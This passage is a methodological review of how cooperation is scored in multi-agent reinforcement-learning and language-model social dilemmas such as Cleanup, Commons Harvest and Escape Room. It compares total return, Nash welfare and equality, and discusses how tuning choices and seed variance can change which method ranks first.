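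### Why the score leaves partners out

*Melting Pot 2.0* gives a practical reason for using the focal average instead of total return. The suite's more than 50 games include some in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Total return is always zero in those games, so it can't distinguish a good agent from a bad one, while the focal average has a clear meaning in every game.

It also keeps the focus on the agents under test. If one focal agent joins six bots, most of the total comes from the bots, and changing the bots could affect the total more than changing the focal agent.

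This score measures only part of what the contest was meant to reward. Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, which they measure as the sum of everyone's returns, but they ranked teams only on the focal agents' returns. To compensate, they chose scenarios in which agents could do well while helping the group, but in some of these scenarios agents could also do well by harming it. The organisers concluded that using several measures of social welfare would have better discouraged antisocial strategies.

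Reporting the background agents' average return, B, would reveal much of this behaviour with almost no extra work, because the test already records it. Readers could also calculate the total return, mF + nB, where n is the number of background agents. In the example above, B falls from 100 to 20 when the focal agents start to exploit the others.

Leibo and colleagues proposed this as a secondary measure in 2021 and tested it in visitor scenarios. Background agents usually earned more alongside agents trained on the group's average return than alongside selfish agents. The exceptions were chemistry and cooking games, where the group-trained agents had not learned to play well and so made poor partners.

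They also measured equality among the background agents, after setting negative returns to zero. In a game based on Chicken, where the worst outcome is for both players to defect, group-trained partners greatly raised the background agents' average return but made returns slightly less equal, because not every background agent could find a generous partner to exploit.

A low B does not prove exploitation, because bots that spend the episode cleaning earn little even with harmless visitors. B is therefore meaningful only when compared with its value for other focal agents in the same scenario. A high B can come from incompetence, since an agent that never finds the orchard leaves more apples for everyone else.

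### Changing the scenarios instead

The next contest, in 2024, used language models in text-based games about negotiating prices, organising a strike and similar problems. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, kept the focal and background populations but chose scenarios more strictly, so that a focal agent should do well if and only if it takes opportunities for mutual gain. A selfish agent then has no profitable way to exploit its partners, so the focal agent's own score is a reasonable measure of cooperation.

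The approach depends on the designers finding every loophole in advance. They deliberately included some uncooperative partners, and some test scenarios let agents exploit others' mistakes. Every entry had to run on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible score in each scenario) to 1 (the best).

Smith and colleagues ranked entries mainly by Elo, a rating system from chess, because raw scores were not comparable between scenarios. The same three entries also led under several other ranking methods. But a ranking doesn't show how much an entry's partners gained or lost.

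### Eight language models with hidden rules

*OpenSocialJax* (October 2026) tests language models both with copies of themselves and with other models. It uses versions of Cleanup and Commons Harvest in which the agents have to discover some of the rules.

In its Cleanup, an agent makes a tool by picking up two parts in order. Four kinds of part give 16 ordered pairs, of which seven make a working tool. Five of these pairs make tools that each clear light waste of one colour, and the other two make tools that lighten darker waste. In its Harvest, apples have five colours and three stages of ripeness. For each colour, hidden rules determine which stage gives the most reward and which regrows fastest after an agent eats the apple. Each game has more than 57 million possible sets of rules.

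A team of five agents plays five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map with the same rules. The agents can't talk to one another or see anyone else's score, and each is told in its prompt that only its own score counts. Between trials, each agent keeps a record of the rules it has found and a short list of lessons it has written for itself. Each team repeats this on three seeds, each with a different map and set of rules.

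The eight models tested were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B. When each team consisted of copies of one model, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest return in both games and one of the most even distributions of return. GPT-6-Sol's returns in Cleanup were just as evenly distributed but much lower.

The effective number of cleaners fell over time for nearly every model. The exception was Qwen3.5-4B, whose agents came to share the work more widely, probably because they took longer to learn how to make the tools. Agents' notes show how some of them became free-riders. One GPT-6-Luna agent had eaten 39 apples without cleaning, while a teammate had cleared 49 squares and eaten nothing. The first agent wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

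The table shows average results for four of the models in Harvest, where every team eventually exhausted its orchard. The number of apples is the return divided by points per apple, so it is approximate.

| Model | Return per agent | Points per apple | Apples per agent | Share eaten at the best stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.5 | 0.84 | 16 | 72% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 10.2 | 0.73 | 14 | 52% |
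| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.3 | 0.69 | 13 | 46% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3 | 0.61 | 14 | 35% |

Claude's agents earned a 63% higher return than Gemma's but ate only about 18% more apples. Most of the difference in return came from eating apples at the right stage. Return therefore overstates how much better Claude's agents preserved the resource, although waiting for an apple to ripen also leaves it on the tree, where it helps other apples regrow.

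Claude's orchards lasted longest in the second trial, and their survival times then declined. From the third trial on, almost all its agents concluded that holding back wasn't worthwhile because others would strip the patches anyway. The other agents were copies of the same model, but the prompts didn't include this information. A team of copies tested this way therefore doesn't show how an agent would treat partners it knew to be like itself.

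### One cooperative agent among four others

The researchers then teamed one Claude Opus 5.5 agent with four agents running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B, GPT-6-Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash. In Cleanup, Claude kept cleaning even after noticing that one partner never did. Its share of the work grew over the trials, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped cleaning. The mixed team collected more apples than any team made up of copies of a single model, except the all-Claude team. Claude's return was far lower than in the all-Claude team, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

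In Harvest, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow because other agents took most of them, though it still chose apples at their best stage. In one run, it zapped the agent that was stripping the most patches and noted that this had not stopped that agent. Claude's return fell to the level of the other models, and the orchard ran out as quickly as it did in those models' own teams.

The incentives can partly explain the contrast. *OpenSocialJax* estimated them using teams of GPT-6-Luna agents, some told to care about the group and others only about themselves. In Harvest, selfish agents earned more than cooperative ones no matter how many of their partners cooperated. In Cleanup, a lone cooperator earned more than a member of an entirely selfish team, because no apples grow unless someone cleans. Claude may therefore have kept cleaning partly out of self-interest. These estimates can't establish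 Claude's motives, though, because they come from another model and some of Claude's partners did clean.

### How each measure ranks the cooperative agent

The table shows what each measure says about Claude in three of the experiments.

| Measure | Cleanup with copies | Cleanup in the mixed team | Harvest in the mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's own return | Highest of the eight models | Far lower than with copies | About the same as the other models |
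| Team's total return | Highest | Higher than every team of copies except Claude's | Probably close to that of the other models' own teams |
| Claude's contribution | Cleaning shared more widely than in other teams | A growing share of the cleaning | No longer leaves apples to regrow |

If Claude were the focal agent in the mixed team and the other four the background, its Melting Pot score would be its own return. In Cleanup, Claude would score lower for doing work that helped its partners. DeepSeek and Qwen, each scored in turn as the focal agent, would score higher for leaving that work to others. Total return would be higher for the team that included Claude, but all five members would get the same credit, including those that hardly cleaned. Ranked by share of cleaning, Claude would be well above DeepSeek and Qwen, regardless of their returns.

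Scoring agents by contribution has problems too. Guo and colleagues also count cleaned water as a sign of cooperation, but the count depends on skill as well as willingness to cooperate. In *OpenSocialJax*, agents that knew two or three working tools cleaned about 15.6 squares per 100 steps of tool-making and cleaning, compared with 9.3 for agents that knew one. An agent can also clean a river that others would have kept clean without it, as in the first Melting Pot scenario above.

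Replacing an agent and measuring how the team's total changes tests its contribution more directly. *OpenSocialJax* concludes that one cooperative agent can sustain the public good, but it did not run the mixed team with another model in Claude's place. Some of the success might have come from the mix of models, since different agents specialised in different stages of cleaning. If a second GPT-6-Sol replaced Claude and the total fell by 100 apples, Claude would have added 100 apples relative to GPT-6-Sol in that team.

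The result could differ with other partners. The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, averages an agent's added value over all the orders in which a team could form. With five models and a simple stand-in for each absent one, this would require 32 different teams. Each team would need up to 30,000 decisions (three seeds, five trials, 400 steps and five agents), for a total of up to 960,000. Replacing one agent at a time would require five teams besides the full one, but it would measure each agent's value only alongside the other four.

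## How the choice of measure changes which method wins

Most papers on these games introduce a training method and compare it with earlier ones, and which method wins can depend on the measure. Two studies report enough figures to show this in detail. Mohamed and colleagues compared ten kinds of learner, and Wei and colleagues compared four.

### Ten learners in Cleanup

Mohamed and colleagues studied whether agents can learn to take one another's rewards into account without seeing them. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then uses that prediction to estimate the rewards of other agents from what it sees them do. For example, an agent that has learned that eating an apple is worth 1 point estimates that another agent gets 1 point for eating an apple.

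The researchers tested three social preferences. A benevolent agent gains when the others' average outcome improves. An agent with a social value orientation puts fixed weights on its own outcome and the others' average. An inequity-averse agent loses when its outcome is worse or better than the others'. Each preference came in three versions, in which agents either saw the others' true rewards, added a social term based on estimated rewards to their own reward, or used the estimates to decide how strongly to reinforce each action. Including a selfish learner, the researchers tested ten methods.

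For each learner, the researchers tried various settings on three seeds and kept the one with the highest mean minus standard deviation, which favours settings that work on every seed. They made this selection once by total return and once by Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the agents' returns. They then trained the chosen settings from scratch on eight new seeds. The table gives the results in five-agent Cleanup for the settings chosen by total return.

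| Preference | Information about others | Total return | Rank | Nash welfare | Rank | Lowest return | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | True rewards | 1,530 | 1 | 70 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Benevolent | Estimates, in the reward | 1,512 | 2 | 85 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Value orientation | True rewards | 1,405 | 3 | 65 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Value orientation | Estimates, in the reward | 1,357 | 4 | 72 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
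| Inequity-averse | Estimates, in the reward | 1,353 | 5 | 270 | 1 | 252 | 1 |
| Benevolent | Estimates, in the update | 1,286 | 6 | 214 | 2 | 83 | 4 |
| Value orientation | Estimates, in the update | 1,205 | 7 | 210 | 3 | 84 | 3 |
| Inequity-averse | True rewards | 964 | 8 | 178 | 4 | 96 | 2 |
| Inequity-averse | Estimates, in the update | 590 | 9 | 102 | 5 | 40 | 5 |
| Selfish | None | 248 | 10 | 37 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

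The four most productive learners rank sixth to ninth on Nash welfare. The rank correlation between total return and Nash welfare is −0.15, so knowing one ranking barely helps predict the other.

The most productive group split into eaters and cleaners. The inequity-averse group with estimated rewards collected about 12% fewer apples but shared them almost equally, so its Nash welfare (270) was almost the same as its average return (271). Its two poorest agents did 51% of the cleaning, compared with 96% in the most productive group and 40% under an equal split.

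This learner adds a look-ahead that credits other agents with rewards they can soon expect. Without it, an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner too. An agent with a strong aversion to being ahead may then stop eating. Adding the look-ahead doubled the group's total return. But when agents could see only a 15 × 15 window of the map, the look-ahead's estimates of the others' rewards were wrong, and the learner collected no apples without a memory and about 400 with one. Which method wins on Nash welfare therefore depends partly on what the agents can see.

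Even measures that combine total return and its distribution can disagree. The next table shows three of the learners in seven-agent Cleanup. The equality scores and Sen's measure (average return times equality) are calculated from the agents' average returns by rank.

| Learner | Total return | Equality | Lowest return | Nash welfare | Sen's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent, true rewards | 2,609 | 0.68 | 0 | 80 | 252 |
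| Benevolent, estimates in the update | 1,953 | 0.71 | 34 | 199 | 199 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates in the reward, no look-ahead | 1,069 | 0.93 | 116 | 151 | 143 |

Each of the three methods wins on at least one measure. Nash welfare greatly lowers the first group's score because two of its agents have zero returns. Sen's measure weights agents only by rank, so the other five agents' high returns make up for those two.

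The choice of measure also affects which settings researchers keep. Mohamed and colleagues tested 108 settings in five-agent Cleanup. Total return was highest for a learner with a social value orientation and access to true rewards, while Nash welfare was highest for the inequity-averse learner with estimates and a look-ahead. With three and seven agents, choosing by total return also led to a learner with true rewards, and choosing by Nash welfare to one with estimates.

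For most of the 108 settings, however, the two measures rose together. When a group collects few apples, nobody can earn much, so both are low. The settings diverged only above about 1,000 apples, where agents shared the extra apples in some settings and a few agents were left with little in others. The choice of measure therefore matters most when comparing methods that already work fairly well.

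### Commons Harvest and Escape Room

In seven-agent Commons Harvest, the most productive learner had a lower Nash welfare than the selfish one.

| Learner | Total return | Nash welfare | Lowest return | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value orientation, true rewards | 744 | 26.5 | 3.2 | 349 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 657 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 195 |
| Benevolent, estimates in the update | 416 | 35.9 | 8.5 | 195 |
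| Control that ignores the others | 302 | 42.0 | 31.2 | 108 |
| Selfish | 211 | 30.1 | 27.9 | 46 |

A control whose agents ignore everyone else had the highest Nash welfare and the highest minimum return. It differs from selfish learning only in how the researchers scaled each agent's own reward. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that high Nash welfare in this game is not evidence of a social preference. It is still evidence of a good outcome, because the control beat selfish learning on all four measures. Welfare measures describe what agents receive, so a researcher who wants to know why they received it needs a control like this one.

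In five-agent Escape Room, several learners reached the optimal total of 17. The lowest individual return in these groups was −1, so ranking by lowest return places them below a group that never moves, where the lowest return is 0. To share the penalty for pulling the lever, the researchers gave each agent a ledger, a running average of every agent's estimated return over roughly the last 100 episodes. An agent whose returns have been higher than the others' gives less weight to its own gains.

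| Group | Total return | Nash welfare | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Inequity-averse, no ledger | 17 | 7.0 | −1 |
| Inequity-averse, with ledger | 13.1 | 7.5 | 1.3 |
| Perfect turn-taking (calculated) | 17 | 8.4 | 3.4 |

Without the ledger, the same three agents paid in every episode. With it, every agent earned a positive average return on all eight seeds, but the group's total was about a quarter below the optimum.

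The loss comes from poor coordination. With the ledger, each agent pulled the lever in the first step with a probability of about 0.35. If the agents chose independently, the probability that exactly three, the number required, would pull it is 10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² = 0.18, which matches the observed frequency. The agents had learned to share lever-pulling over time but not to agree on whose turn it was. More accurate records of past returns did not help. Perfect turn-taking would be fairer and would lose nothing, so fairness does not require losing that quarter.

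### Altruism and fairness with two agents

Wei and colleagues' study, posted online in July 2026 with a 2022 conference reference, tested whether agents cooperate better if they care about both their partner's return and equality. Each agent learns to increase

u = (αR₁^ρ + (1 − α)R₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where R₁ is its own future return, R₂ is its partner's, and α is the weight on itself. When ρ is 1, u is an ordinary weighted average. Lower values of ρ reduce u when the returns are unequal.

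In Cleanup, the researchers set α to 0.3 and ρ to 0.2. If both agents earn 50, u is 50. If the agent earns 100 and its partner earns nothing, u is 0.3⁵ × 100 ≈ 0.24, so the agent has almost no reason to keep everything for itself.

Pairs of agents played a difficult version of Cleanup in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. The table gives averages over ten seeds. Both equality scores use the N − 1 version of the formula, so their minimum is 0.

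| Agents learn from | Total return per step | Equality | Cleaning per step | Equality of labour | Return per unit of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both returns, with a fairness preference | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 1.03 |
| The pair's average reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Own reward, with inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Own reward | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.67 |

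The combined preference wins on every measure, but the order of the other three methods depends on the measure. Learning from the pair's average reward ranks second on total return and last on equality. Compared with learning from each agent's own reward, it raises the total by half and cuts the poorer agent's share from about 17% to 3%. In a 1,000-step episode, the two agents get roughly 175 and 5 apples instead of 100 and 20.

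One agent did all the cleaning under both methods. An agent that learns only from its own reward has to return to the orchard to earn anything. With a shared reward, the cleaner also gains from every apple its partner eats, so it can stay at the river. This probably explains why cleaning rose from 0.18 to 0.28.

Wei and colleagues also varied the two parts of the preference separately. Lowering α, which means more altruism, increased cleaning, but equality fell sharply when α was extremely low. Lowering ρ, which means more concern for fairness, barely changed the amount of cleaning but made both the work and the rewards more equal.

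In two-agent Harvest, the measures disagree about first place.

| Agents learn from | Total return per step | Rank | Equality | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both returns, with a fairness preference | 0.72 | 1 | 0.96 | 2 |
| The pair's average reward | 0.58 | 2 | 0.88 | 4 |
| Own reward | 0.49 | 3 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Own reward, with inequity aversion | 0.43 | 4 | 0.93 | 3 |

The selfish pair had the most equal earnings. Over 1,000 steps, its agents earned about 247 and 243 apples, while the agents with the combined preference earned about 374 and 346. A researcher who ranked methods by equality alone would therefore choose the selfish pair, even though each agent in the other pair earned at least 40% more than either selfish agent.

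### When equality really costs output

In some games, agents cannot achieve both the highest total return and equal returns. Kim and Sycara (2025) built such a game, Unfair Coins, in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*. A green agent and a red agent each earn 1 point for any coin they collect, but an agent loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Fifteen of every 16 coins are green.

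The total return is highest when each agent collects only its own colour, but then the green agent gets almost all of it. To even out the returns, the green agent has to let the red agent take some green coins. If the agents collect every coin and these green coins make up a share x of all coins, the green agent earns 15/16 − 3x per coin and the red agent earns 1/16 + x, so the total falls to 1 − 2x.

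| Share of all coins that are green and go to the red agent | Green agent | Red agent | Total | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.94 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 12.5% | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 21.9% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.28 |

The first row has the highest total, the second has the highest Nash welfare, and the third has the highest minimum return. Better training cannot remove this conflict between the measures, because each coin that changes hands lowers the total by 2 points. The Commons Harvest game of Demir and colleagues, in which apples are worth more to some agents than to others, has a similar conflict if the harvest is fixed.

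Division of labour is a less clear case, though it can raise output. In the two-agent Cleanup experiments of *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (2023), pairs that failed to divide the work hardly cleaned, so no apples grew. With six agents, *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022) found that four apple pickers and two cleaners consistently earned the most, while three of each earned less.

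But agents can take turns cleaning, and what they lose by switching roles is mainly travel time. An agent that walks for 10 steps at each switch loses 20% of its time if it switches every 50 steps, but only 5% if it switches every 200. Agents can also keep fixed roles and share the rewards. The 2022 study on teams reports high total reward and equality between teams, although a team can have a good average even if one of its members cleans and eats nothing.

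### Comparing the best attainable points

If one method produces more total reward and another shares reward more equally, one or both may have trained badly. The difference alone doesn't show that the game forces a trade-off between total reward and equality.

In Wei and colleagues' Cleanup results, learning from average reward rather than own reward seems to trade equality for output. But agents trained on the combined preference achieved a total of 0.31, compared with 0.18 for agents trained on the total. Agents that had fully learned to maximise the total would have reached at least 0.31, so those that reached 0.18 had failed to learn this fully.

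Kim and Sycara trained agents on both their own return and the group's average. When improving one would reduce the other, their method favours whichever is lower and removes the part of the update that would reduce the other. In four-agent Cleanup, it matched the total return of training on the group's average, with a Gini coefficient of 0.22 instead of 0.56. It also had the highest Nash welfare, and its lowest individual return was higher than any other method's. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report that agents trained on a fairness objective beat agents trained on total return, even by that measure.

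A practical way to look for a trade-off is to rule out, as before, any method that another matches or beats on both measures. Applied to total return and lowest return in Mohamed and colleagues' five-agent Cleanup, this leaves only three of the ten learners:

| Learner | Total return | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Value orientation, true rewards | 1,405 | 5 |
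| Inequity-averse, estimates in the reward | 1,353 | 252 |

The benevolent learner with estimates in the update scores 1,286 and 83, which is worse than the inequity-averse learner on both measures. It might look like a reasonable compromise if the most productive learner were its only competitor.

The best results so far can show that an apparent trade-off is avoidable. When a trade-off remains, a better method might still improve on both measures, so proving that it is unavoidable requires an argument from the rules of the game, as in Unfair Coins.

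In the Cleanup results from *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, aiming to raise the lowest individual return reduced the total return of Sonnet's programs by 18%, but reduced that of Gemini's by only about 1%. Most of Sonnet's loss therefore came from the quality of its programs, which had trouble coordinating changes of role, rather than from the pursuit of fairness. In the better of Sonnet's two runs, the loss was only about 6%.

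In Gathering, the same study found no need to aim for fairness. Programs selected only for total return had average equality scores of 0.96 to 0.98, because all agents face the same drawbacks and opportunities. In Cleanup, someone has to bear the burden of cleaning, so a group can be productive without being equal.

Poor training can also produce perfect equality. Another method revised only the instructions given to Sonnet, with the aim of raising the lowest return among the agents. In one of its Cleanup results, all the agents cleaned and none ate. The equality score was 1.00, but the group lost 2.87 points per step.

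In other tasks too, skill affects how much fairness appears to reduce performance. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies* (2021) varied agents' skill in a cooperative task. Fairness reduced the performance of highly skilled teams little or not at all, but less skilled teams needed unequal roles to keep their performance up. This fits the results from *OpenSocialJax*, where the productive Claude teams also shared their returns evenly, while the models with the lowest returns had the most unequal distributions.

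### Tuning on one measure and comparing on another

Every learning method has settings, such as the strength of a social preference, and researchers usually keep those that score best in preliminary runs. If a team tunes one of two equally capable methods for Nash welfare and the other for total return, the first will probably look fairer and the second more productive, even if either could have achieved both results.

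Mohamed and colleagues guarded against this by tuning every learner for each measure. Tuning the benevolent learner with true rewards for Nash welfare raised its Nash welfare only from 70 to 87 and lowered its total from 1,530 to 1,159. The inequity-averse learner's Nash welfare was still far higher, at 270, so the choice of tuning measure does not explain the gap. With five agents, the two measures led to the same settings for 16 of the 21 learners the researchers examined, which included variants and controls.

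Tuning for Nash welfare can also select poor settings. In Commons Harvest, several learners tuned this way collected only 209 to 214 apples, about the same as selfish agents. Earnings in these groups were equal because they were low for everyone, and the groups' preliminary runs were consistent, which the selection rule rewards.

Other comparisons are harder to check. Wei and colleagues chose α and ρ in a preliminary search but do not say which measure they based the choice on. They also do not describe a similar search for the strength of inequity aversion in the method they compared against, so more careful tuning could explain some of their method's lead. Kim and Sycara's method has a weight that balances individual and group returns when the two do not conflict. They used 0.8 in Harvest and report that Nash welfare was highest for weights between 0.7 and 0.8. They also compare methods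 on Nash welfare, so that comparison may favour their method slightly. This is less of a concern when comparing it with the simplest alternative, which they gave the same weight.

The fairest way to compare methods is to tune each one separately for each measure, with the same number of trials, and then test the chosen settings on new seeds.

### Differences smaller than the spread between seeds

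A ranking can also change because of chance. In five-agent Cleanup, the most productive learner collected a total of 1,530 ± 289 apples, and the inequity-averse learner with estimates collected 1,353 ± 93 (95% intervals over eight seeds). If the runs are independent, the difference of 177 apples has a 95% interval from about −120 to 470, so the data are compatible with sharing the work not reducing the total. The gap in Nash welfare, 270 ± 19 against 70 ± 34, is much more reliable.

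If the true difference in total output is 177 apples and the runs remain equally variable, researchers would need about 33 seeds per learner for an 80% chance of detecting it. Eight seeds are therefore enough to establish the difference in distribution but not in total output.

Tuning on three seeds adds more noise. For the learner with a social value orientation and true rewards, the settings chosen by total return earned a total return of 1,405 ± 316 on the new seeds, and those chosen by Nash welfare earned 1,710 ± 499. The settings chosen by total return had slightly higher Nash welfare (65 against 61), so each choice did better on the measure that the researchers had not used to select it. With the settings chosen by Nash welfare, this learner would have ranked first on total return in the table of ten learners instead of third.

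Scores from tuning also tend to be too high, because the best of many noisy results is partly due to luck. The benevolent learner with estimates in the update collected 1,551 apples on the tuning seeds but 1,286 on new seeds. This 17% drop is larger than the 12% gap between the most productive learner and the most equal one. A paper that reported its own method on the tuning seeds and other methods on new seeds could easily reverse their ranking.

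Rare failures are even harder to detect with three seeds. In Commons Harvest, the benevolent learner with estimates in the reward had a mean total return of −1,604 ± 4,721 with the settings chosen by total return, and 214 ± 2 with those chosen by Nash welfare. The settings chosen by total return had done well in tuning, but on the new seeds heavy losses from the fining beam dominated the average.

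Wei and colleagues' Cleanup experiment gives good evidence that the combined preference outperforms learning from average reward. The totals are 0.31 and 0.18, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.02 over ten seeds. The order of the methods below the combined preference is less certain, because the standard deviation printed for inequity aversion is 0.60, more than four times its mean of 0.14, which suggests either a misprint or an extreme run. Their Harvest comparison used a single seed, so it cannot establish that selfish learners are generally more equal than agents with the combined preference. Kim and Sycara used four seeds, and in Harvest they report a Gini coefficient of 0.087 for inequity aversion and 0.093 for their own method. They give no spread, and a difference that small is a poor basis for ranking the two methods.
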